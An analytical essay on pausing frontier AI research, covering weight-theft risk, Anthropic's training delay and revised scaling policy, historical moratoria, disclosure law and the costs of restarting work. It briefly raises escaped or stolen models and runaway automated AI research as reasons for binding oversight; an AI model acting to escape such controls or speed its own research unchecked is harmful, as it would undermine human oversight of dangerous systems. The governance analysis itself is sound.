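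If the company improves its security during the pause, that is a reason to pause even if the alarm about runaway research is false, because thieves can steal the weights of well-behaved models too. In the earlier worked example, a permanent loss of about 9% of the project's value cancelled the advantage of pausing over carrying on while testing. If pausing also avoided leaks worth 2 in that example, the loss would have to reach about 12% to cancel the advantage.

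Leaks count against a long pause, however. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone copies the company's best model. The chance of a theft is then about 7% during a six-week pause and 26% during a six-month one. The company would run the same risk if it kept working, but it would also be building a successor to the stolen model, whereas a paused company would lose its whole lead.

Rivals catch up during a long pause even if nobody steals anything. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for six, its model remains the most capable for the first three months. After that, its rivals have the most capable weights in the industry, and whether those weights leak depends on the rivals' security. The company that paused is no longer the main target, but it also has no influence over how well the most dangerous model is guarded.

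### Why Anthropic put off training to protect weights

By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay comes at about the right time, because the company put off pretraining before the new weights existed. The delay was meant to improve both alignment and weight security, but a company can correct some alignment failures after training, by training the model further or restricting its use, and it can't do either with weights that someone else already has. A more capable model is also more attractive to thieves, so defences that were adequate for the last generation may not be adequate for the next.

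Starting pretraining six weeks later should also mean finishing about six weeks later, which gives the security staff more time before there is a finished model to protect. This is true even though Anthropic could have improved its security during training, when the half-trained weights are worth much less than finished ones. Anthropic had begun to add staff well before November. Axios reported in September that it had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams.

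Some invented numbers show what the extra time might be worth. Suppose that, without a delay, the model would be ready six weeks before the security work was finished. The chance of theft is 3% a month until that work is finished and 1% a month afterwards. Rivals match the model six months after its original completion date. Without a delay, there is an 8.7% chance that someone steals the model while it is still ahead. A six-week delay reduces that chance to 4.4%.

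Even so, a company that cared only about its lead would not delay. In a theft, the company loses whatever lead it has left at the time. In this example, the delay saves about a week of lead on average but uses up six weeks for certain. It would break even on lead only if the monthly chance of theft before the security work was finished were about 20%. The case for waiting therefore depends on the harm that stolen weights could do to everyone else, and a company that delays for this reason gives up lead mostly for other people's benefit.

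### How long a leak matters

People who favour carrying on can reply that open-weight models quickly catch up with a leaked model. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach abilities comparable to those its agents had in July. If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling every four months, then six months after a theft the stolen model will manage tasks only about a third as long as the newest models can, and after a year only an eighth as long. On this view, a leak gives outsiders these abilities a few months earlier than they would otherwise have had them.

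Wider access to capable models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

The reply works well if the thief only uses the stolen model, but less well if the thief is a rival that builds on it. If theft moves a rival forward by three months and both companies then improve at the same speed, the rival stays three months further along, just as a company that pauses for six weeks stays six weeks behind. The rival keeps that gain even after the stolen model becomes obsolete, unless something else holds it back, such as a shortage of chips.

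An old model also keeps its abilities when a better one appears. If it could break into a hospital's computers in March, it can still do so in September unless the hospital has fixed the security flaws. Whether a leak does lasting damage therefore depends heavily on what the model can do. A leaked model that is slightly better than its rivals at writing software might matter for a few months. If the model could build the kind of botnet that Amodei describes, a few months might be enough to do lasting damage.

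## The case for binding rules, and whether they are harder to undo

If a stolen or escaped model could do lasting damage, a pause protects people only while the company keeps to it. Supporters of binding rules argue that an internal pause is unreliable when the pressure to resume is strongest, because the managers who called it can easily end it when a rival releases a better model or investors grow impatient, without having to tell anyone outside the company.

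The proposal for early internal pauses also assumes that public commitments and state action are hard to undo. Past moratoria and rules can help test this assumption.

### Keeping a promise to oneself

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the first problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. People foresee that once the houses are standing, a dam will be worth its cost, so they ignore the announcement and build, and the government then builds the dam. The government makes a sensible choice at every step, yet it would have done better under a law that stopped it from changing its mind.

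The same thing can happen to a company's pause. In the earlier worked example, carrying on after the test gives a warning loses 114 on average, counting the harm to everybody. But a company that counts only a fifth of the harm expects a benefit of 64 and a loss of 36, so it gains about 29 by carrying on. It would pause, run the test, get a warning and resume anyway, so the pause would delay the research without preventing any harm.

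Suppose the company promises to obey the test, and the promise earns it trust worth 10 from recruits, customers and regulators. If the pause reduces the company's payoff by 2, keeping the promise is worth 84, compared with 80 for carrying on without a pause. When a warning arrives, though, the company gains 29 by breaking its word. Even if it then lost all 10 from trust, it would still be about 19 ahead. Anyone who can work this out will not believe the promise, so it earns no trust and the company is left with 80. If an outside authority could impose a penalty of more than 29 for resuming after a warning, people would believe the promise and the company would be better off, so it could want to be bound in this way.

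A binding rule also has a drawback, because it still applies if the test turns out to be bad. Suppose the company learns that its test gives a warning for half of safe models and half of dangerous ones. A warning then doesn't help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and carrying on is worth 40 even counting all of the harm. A company with discretion would ignore the warning, but a company bound by the rule would have to stop.

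### How Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

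The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

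Anthropic (2026) also explained why the old thresholds had not worked. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards at the higher levels may also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

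Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, adds a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks for himself, not the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his account shows how a promise can fail without anyone breaking it, because the company that would have to pause also judges whether it has reached the threshold.

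Karnofsky also thinks that a promise can commit a company to the wrong thing. The old policy led Anthropic to work hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, to protect its weights. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic may have neglected duller security work that protects against many kinds of attack. This is a real case of the bad test in the worked example. It is a good argument against fixing the details of safeguards years ahead, but a weaker one against promising to stop and let an outsider look when a threshold is in doubt.

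Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A company that publishes a report admitting high risk and then carries on will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will loosen their own policies without adding anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation.

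Williams and Freund's final view was more favourable. The old commitment already allowed exceptions. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, and its second let the company do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think it better to admit this than to keep a promise that the company would not follow. Many people had nonetheless taken the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Even someone who thinks the old promise was unworkable has a reason to hold its failure against the company, because nobody should believe a company's next promise if it can break one without consequence.

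Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful rival, which is when a promise to pause would matter most, given that the leading American companies are a few months apart.

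Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice. Between April 2 and May 26, 2026, Anthropic put three more versions into effect.

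Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's August slowdown is partial evidence against him, since OpenAI was following its own written framework when it restricted work on Astra. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests a company can also pause without having promised to. But both interruptions lasted weeks, and neither company has shown that it would continue one for months while a rival overtook it.

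### Whether states can undo a pause

Governments and professional bodies have paused research or technology many times and later let it resume. These cases differ in who had the power to end the pause.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They had no legal power to enforce this, but researchers largely complied. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and began to ease them within a few years. A version is still in force. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and replaced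 the halt with an ordinance the next year.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban, but no treaty supported the moratorium. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by exploding a bomb on September 1, 1961, a day or so after announcing that it would resume. The United States tested underground two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, which it could hardly have done without preparing during the moratorium.

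In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments that could make these viruses more dangerous or help them spread. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The stop was to last until the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board finished its recommendations in May 2016, but the NIH lifted the pause only in December 2017, when the health department had a system for reviewing risky proposals. By then, the NIH had allowed about ten of the 21 projects initially affected to continue.

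Italy acted much faster. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. About two weeks later the authority published a list of changes it wanted, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on April 28.

The European Union postponed some of its AI rules before they began to apply. Under its AI Act, companies that supply AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices, were to meet new requirements from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the product. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

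In December 2026, news organisations reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, had asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials feared China might steal the research, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. A day later, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, so the NSA must have made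 at least some of its requests well before December.

| Measure | How long it lasted | Who ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Seven months | Scientists, at a conference | Safety guidelines, which the NIH later eased |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 34 months | The Soviet Union, by testing | No limit until the treaty of 1963 |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | 38 months | The NIH | Review of risky proposals before funding |
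| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Four weeks | The data protection authority | Changes to the service, and an investigation |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Postponed by 12 or 16 months before they began | EU lawmakers | The same duties with later dates |
| NSA request on cryptography | Since about October 2026 | Nobody yet | Possible permanent rules |

Public and state action can sometimes be undone. All four stops that have ended did so within about three years, and Anthropic's public promise to pause lasted 29 months, which is in the same range. State action is still slower to undo than an internal pause, since OpenAI lifted its September halt within two weeks. But Italy's stop lasted four weeks, which is much closer to the length of OpenAI's halt than to that of the stop in the United States.

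The most important difference is who can lift the measure. The Italian authority could restore ChatGPT on its own. Lifting the gain-of-function pause required several agencies to agree on a policy, and the EU needed a new law. An AI regulator with the power to lift its own order could respond almost as quickly as a company's managers if it had the staff and information to judge the case.

The nuclear testing moratorium shows the risk of making a pause too easy to undo. No treaty bound the three governments, so any one of them could end the arrangement for all three and face no penalty beyond criticism. The 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground, is still in force.

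These cases also make state action look more reversible than it usually is, because nearly all of them were temporary from the start. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land is a less favorable example. The aviation regulator introduced it in 1973 because of sonic booms, and it was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal it. If aircraft designers had learned in 1990 how to avoid the boom, the ban would have done nothing useful for 35 years.

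### Why rules outlast their reasons

One reason binding rules can be harder to undo is that repealing them takes effort. The EU needed eight months to change a date, even with wide support for the delay. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. Such slowness is a reason to fear a mistaken law, but also to start writing a necessary one early. If a company plans to pause internally first and ask for legislation once the evidence is clear, the legislation may arrive after the danger.

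A rule also creates groups that want to keep it. Companies that have paid to comply don't want a competitor to avoid the same cost, and auditors and officials earn their living from the rule. In the proposal that Amodei describes, the government could authorise private organisations to test AI models, and these would have a commercial interest in keeping the tests. This support grows with time, which may be why the EU could postpone its high-risk duties fairly easily, when few businesses had come to rely on them.

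A complete stop has the opposite effect, because the people it hurts are easy to identify and want it to end. When the US government froze virologists' grants, the virologists pressed for exemptions, and about half of the projects got one. This probably explains why, in the table, the moratoria on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research gave way to lighter rules that lasted much longer, since hardly anyone had a strong interest in abolishing a safety review. A company that fears a permanent burden from state action should therefore worry less about an emergency halt than about the rules that replace it. The NSA may be moving toward rules of this kind. The Reuters report describes plans to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency a first look at significant findings.

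The remaining reason is political credit. Officials who persuade colleagues and voters to accept a costly restriction will look foolish if they soon reverse it, so they may keep it longer than they should. If they do reverse it, Bostrom warned, people may be less willing to pause next time. Similarly, Karnofsky thinks that if a company slows down alone before the evidence is convincing, most people would see it as crying wolf.

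The cases give only mixed support to this fear. Italy's data protection authority issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, less than two years after it had let ChatGPT return. In May 2025 the US, under President Trump, again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but this took seven years, the Covid-19 pandemic and a long argument about the pandemic's origin. An authority with a standing power can probably use it again after a false alarm more easily than a politician can assemble a new majority.

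### Making a rule easier to undo

The simplest way to make a rule easier to undo is to give it an expiry date. The rule then ends unless the people who want to keep it act to renew it, instead of continuing by default.

Whether an expiry date is an improvement depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. In the worked example, stopping safe research loses 100 and continuing dangerous research does harm of 500. If a legislature restricts the research for two years and then learns whether the alarm was true, it might still have only a 50% chance of passing a law to repeal or renew the restriction. Half of the mistaken restrictions would then survive without an expiry date, while half of the necessary ones would lapse with one. If the alarm has a 10% chance of being true, the expiry date avoids an expected loss of 45 and adds an expected harm of 25. At 20%, it avoids 40 and adds 50. The two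 are equal at about 17%. An expiry date therefore suits a rule that lawmakers pass on weak evidence, but it becomes dangerous as the evidence gets stronger.

Expiry dates have very different results in practice. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But a ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos has lasted since 1996, even though Congress has to renew it every year as part of the budget. When a rule has determined supporters, renewal becomes routine and the expiry date makes little difference.

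A review date is weaker because it obliges somebody to examine the rule and perhaps publish the result, but the rule continues if they do nothing. It works best when the reviewer can also change the rule. In the gain-of-function pause, the advisory board could only advise, and the government lifted the stop 19 months after the board finished its work.

Thresholds limit a rule to the cases that justify it. Anthropic's legislative proposal would require outside testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Companies can calculate in advance how much computing a model will take, but the threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with less. EU lawmakers dealt with this in the AI Act by letting the Commission change the computing threshold. A threshold based on capability stays relevant for longer, but it brings back the problem Anthropic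 had with biology, where nobody could say for certain whether a model had crossed the threshold.

A list of conditions can work better than any of these if the authority knows what changes it wants. Italy's order ended quickly because OpenAI could work through a list of changes, such as clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to training on their data. Regulators could write a similar list for the security of model weights. They would find it much harder to write one for a pause over runaway acceleration, for the same reason that companies do.

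Lawmakers can also write a lasting law that imposes only temporary pauses. For example, Amodei wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model in capability research. The law would stay in force, but each wait would end automatically. If the wait proved too long, companies would lose a few weeks per model until lawmakers changed it. A permanent cap on research would not limit the harm from a mistake in this way.

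Amodei's main proposal, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks. Third parties would test for four dangers, one of which is automated research that could accelerate the others. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. But a power over release would do little to stop a company from using an unreleased model for automated research in its own laboratories. To prevent that, the law would have to cover internal deployment, as the mandatory wait would.

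### When a company has to tell people

Companies and governments can each keep a pause secret or announce it. The NSA's request was state action, but VandeHei reports that it stayed secret for months. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Anthropic's delay was a private decision, but Amodei announced it. If a government can lift a pause quietly, outsiders have no more assurance that it will hold than they have with a company's secret pause, and no way to argue that it has gone on too long.

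Once the company has announced a pause, resuming early becomes harder because journalists ask why and a regulator can quote the company's own restart conditions. In the worked example, the announcement raises the penalty for breaking the promise, but nobody knows whether the penalty then exceeds the necessary 29.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, now requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise close to binding. But that penalty is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in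 the Responsible Scaling Policy may not lead to a penalty.

Since November 19, 2026, Anthropic has also had duties to shareholders. Its stock market listing raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after the listing.

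US securities law requires listed companies to report certain events within four business days, including a cyberattack that would matter to investors, but a pause in research is not one of them. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud. A listed company could therefore keep a short internal pause private.

That changes if the company has said something that the pause makes misleading. If managers tell investors that the next model is on schedule when they have just stopped training it, shareholders can sue. Quarterly reports also must describe known developments reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, which could include a long delay to a major model. Managers who tell one large investor about a pause generally have to tell the public too. Staff who know about an important pause before the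 public does are not allowed to trade on that information.

These duties make it harder for a listed company to pretend to pause, because a false announcement could mislead investors as well as the public. They also make it harder to resume quietly if investors are still relying on what the company told them. But they give managers a reason to keep a pause short, or to call it something else, so that they don't have to report it. A fall in the share price would hurt the employees who own shares, who also have to judge whether the danger is real. Investors will also want a restart date, but a company waiting for evidence shouldn't end its pause on a fixed date.

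A company cannot undo a disclosure. Anthropic said that it and OpenAI had consulted closely with the government about what to reveal and when. After the NSA and technology companies announced on December 2 that some important cryptography was weaker than people had believed, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The Jerusalem Post also reports that Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption. The companies can restart their cryptography research, but attackers will still know that there are weaknesses to find.

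## What it costs a research organisation to stop and restart

A company that can lift its own pause still has to restart the work. Opponents of pauses often warn of lost momentum, which can mean that training runs go out of date, chips sit idle while the company keeps paying for them, staff forget what they knew or leave, teams' schedules stop fitting together, or products reach customers late. Some of these losses are large, but others are the same loss counted twice.

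The restart cost is what a company loses beyond the time spent paused. The company can measure it by comparing its output after the restart with its normal output. If research runs at 60% of its normal rate on the first working day and climbs steadily to 100% over ten days, the average shortfall is 20%, so the company loses two days of work on top of the pause. OpenAI could make this calculation, since it already tracks its agents' workdays and the computing power that each kind of training uses.

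A company incurs the restart cost only if it resumes, which happens in 86% of cases in the worked example. Pausing in that example is at most 7.5 better than carrying on while testing, and a restart cost of R reduces that advantage by 0.86R.

### Training runs that go stale

Stopping a training run for a few hours costs very little because the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and settings from which the run can continue. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, in 54 days of pretraining its largest model. The run still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training.

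A stop of weeks or months is different, because researchers find better methods in the meantime. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved about every eight months. A run designed after a pause of t months would then need only 2^(−t/8) times as much computing as the old design. If the company had finished a share s of the old run, completing it takes 1 − s. Starting again is cheaper if

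s < 1 − 2^(−t/8).

After a six-week stop, the company should abandon the old run only if it was less than about 11% complete. After a six-month stop, that threshold rises to about 41%.

Research probably moves faster now. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Anthropic had recently said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, defined as making two years of past progress in one. If methods improve twice as fast, the figures rise to about 21% and 65%. A run that is a quarter finished would survive a six-week stop either way, but few runs would survive a year.

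A company that delays a run before it starts has nothing to throw away, and it can build the newer methods into the design. If the company finds during a pause that a half-trained model is dangerous, it may have to discard the model, but that loss comes from the model's fault rather than the pause.

### What factories and shops forget

Economists have measured how quickly organisations lose know-how when they slow down. Their starting point is the learning curve, in which the labour needed for each unit falls as the firm gains experience:

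L = A × E^(−b)

Here L is labour per unit, E is experience, A is a constant and b sets how fast the firm learns. The traditional version measures experience by everything the firm has ever made. That total can never fall, so on this version a pause destroys no know-how at all. Studies of forgetting let experience fade:

E(t) = λE(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

where q is a month's output and λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next.

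*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studies the labour Lockheed used to build its L-1011 airliner. Labour per plane fell steeply at first but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, which the traditional learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 61% of its experience from one year to the next, a loss of about 4% a month. Only part of that experience carried over to a new version of the plane.

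Forgetting was much faster in a study of pizza stores. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 stores in Pennsylvania every week for a year and a half. The cost of each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the stores lost about 17% of that experience a week. Stores learned from each other only if they had the same owner.

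The most disputed case is the American shipyards of the Second World War. According to kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, and Peter Thompson later put the loss at 3% to 6%. A yard would lose about half its knowledge in a year at 6% a month and about 31% at 3%, though kingcnut gives half for the whole range. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used new data from the National Archives and found that the true rate "may well be zero".

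The table shows what each estimate implies for a six-week halt in production, assuming each doubling of a firm's experience cuts labour per unit by 20%, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing.

| Study | Experience lost in a month | Lost in six idle weeks | Extra labour per unit at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza stores (Darr, Argote and Epple) | More than half | 67% | 43% |
| Shipyards (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 15–25% | 20–33% | 7–14% |
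| Aircraft (Benkard) | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Shipyards (Thompson) | 0–6% | 0–8% | 0–3% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers could observe. A shipyard that switches to a harder design needs more labour per ship, and if the switch isn't recorded, the workers seem to have forgotten something. Thompson had archive data, so he could account for which ships each yard was building.

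The early gains also did not come entirely from learning. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) shows that at Calship, one of the largest yards, the impressive rise in output per worker came with more machinery and lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. Gains from adding machinery stop once a yard has all its machines. A researcher who credits those gains to experience then has to assume that workers forgot what they had learned to explain why the gains ended.

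Benkard's aircraft result met a similar objection. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski modelled the production of Lockheed's L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, accounting for parts shortages, strikes, and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained most of the rise in costs that Benkard had attributed to forgetting (Clement 2011, *Is forgetting a problem?*). Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the MD-80's costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew its assembly line well. But they had data on parts shortages only for McDonnell Douglas and had to use a substitute for Lockheed.

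The strikes these economists examined are the closest parallel in these studies to a short pause. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept working on the line, and the economists argue that an organisation loses less knowledge if its managers understand production.

Organisations also differ. Pizza stores tend to have high staff turnover, and their workers hold much of a store's knowledge. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their crews to separate the effect of staff turnover from that of fading individual skills, and found that turnover contributed about twice as much to forgetting.

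### How far this carries over to AI research

An AI company writes down far more of what it knows than a shipyard did. Its code, experiment logs and weights survive a pause unchanged, and an agent can read the record of an interrupted task and continue it. The staff also stay at work during a pause of several weeks, as the aircraft managers did. Forgetting in the ordinary sense therefore probably lowers an AI company's productivity by a few percent at most after a six-week pause, and perhaps by no measurable amount.

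The main exception is knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which surprising result was a fluke or which failed idea deserves another try. A company loses this knowledge when the people who hold it leave, and stopping work on new models gives those who most want to build them a reason to go. Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving several of its most senior capability leads to safety and security work. This affects the capability teams much as resignations would, except that the leads can still answer questions and can move back.

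Some of the knowledge may also be hard to use without a particular model. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and if the company had to withdraw the version that wrote part of it, the engineers and an older model would have to work out how that part functions from the code and the logs. They would have the withdrawn model's help again once the company restored access.

AI research becomes outdated faster than shipbuilding, because a yard that reopened after six weeks would still be building the same ship. What a researcher has learned about one model's quirks may not apply to its successor, just as only part of Lockheed's experience carried over to a new version of its plane. This makes a long pause more damaging, but forgetting matters less, because losing knowledge that would have been useless in three months does little harm.

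### Chips the company has already paid for

Computing is the easiest cost to price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 before its stock market listing, disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion comes to about $194 million a day, slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue of about $184 million a day.

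Most of this spending would continue during a pause. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a computing contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). A six-week pause would end before the notice period did, so Anthropic would still pay about $1.7 billion on this contract. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, $213.8 billion has conditions attached or can be terminated (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). The termination rights could matter in a pause of a year or more.

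Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If research keeps the same 80% share of computing payments, leaving all the research chips idle would waste about $155 million a day, or $6.5 billion in six weeks. This is a rough upper figure, because some of the payments may be for capacity that isn't yet running. At the average rate of the first half of 2026, six weeks of research computing cost about $2.3 billion.

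Anthropic owes these billions whether it pauses or not, so they don't add to what it loses by falling behind. A pause would also lose the research the chips would have done, but the loss of the company's lead already includes much of that. The bill is still a rough guide to how much the company expects the research to be worth, since it would not otherwise have signed the contracts.

A partial pause loses much less, because the chips do something else. If the company finds other work for a share u of the chips, and that work is worth v times as much to it as the original work, it loses the fraction

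1 − uv

of what the chips cost. After OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing that this freed. With u = 0.85 and v = 0.8, the loss is 32%. For six weeks of all Anthropic's research computing, this would be about $2.1 billion instead of $6.5 billion, and the real delay covers only one training stage of one model.

However, the company also loses little from a pause if it moves the freed chips to other capability research, and such a pause hardly slows it down. Chips moved to alignment or security work keep their value without feeding the research loop, though the company may assign such work a low v if it ignores the benefit to others.

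Anthropic could also use the chips freed by a pause to serve customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic is presumably short of chips if it rents at those prices, so a research pause might let some of the expensive rentals lapse. Chips suited to training don't always serve customers efficiently, but the saving would be in cash, unlike most of the cost of idle capacity.

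### Schedules and products

The teams in an AI company depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can't start on a new model until pretraining ends, and the safety testers and product teams wait for both. If a team is still busy with the previous model, a two-week stop at an earlier stage may not delay it. But a short stop can cause a long delay. Suppose three projects take turns on the same cluster for eight weeks each, and a two-week stop makes the first project miss its turn. If the other two go ahead as planned, the first waits 16 weeks.

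Late products cost a company revenue. Kahn notes that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, but $70.7 billion to pay within a year. It needs its sales to keep growing, and new models help.

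A delay of weeks probably doesn't threaten those payments. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a scenario near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so it should have enough margin to absorb a disappointing quarter. A year-long pause could use up that margin, especially if rivals kept releasing models.

### Comparing pauses by restart cost

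The 2026 pauses differ mostly in which of these costs they cause:

| Type of pause | Training runs | Chips | Know-how | Schedules and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a run before it starts | Nothing to discard, and the design can improve | The company can plan other uses | Smaller experiments keep it fresh | The next model is late by about the length of the delay |
| Stop a run midway | The checkpoint survives but goes stale | A large cluster needs other work at short notice | Little lost | Later teams lose their turn |
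| Hold back one model from internal research | None stop | None idle | Staff go back to an older model | Research slows, but products need not |
| Stop everything | All go stale | Nearly all research chips idle | Fades slowly, then faster as staff leave | Everything is late |

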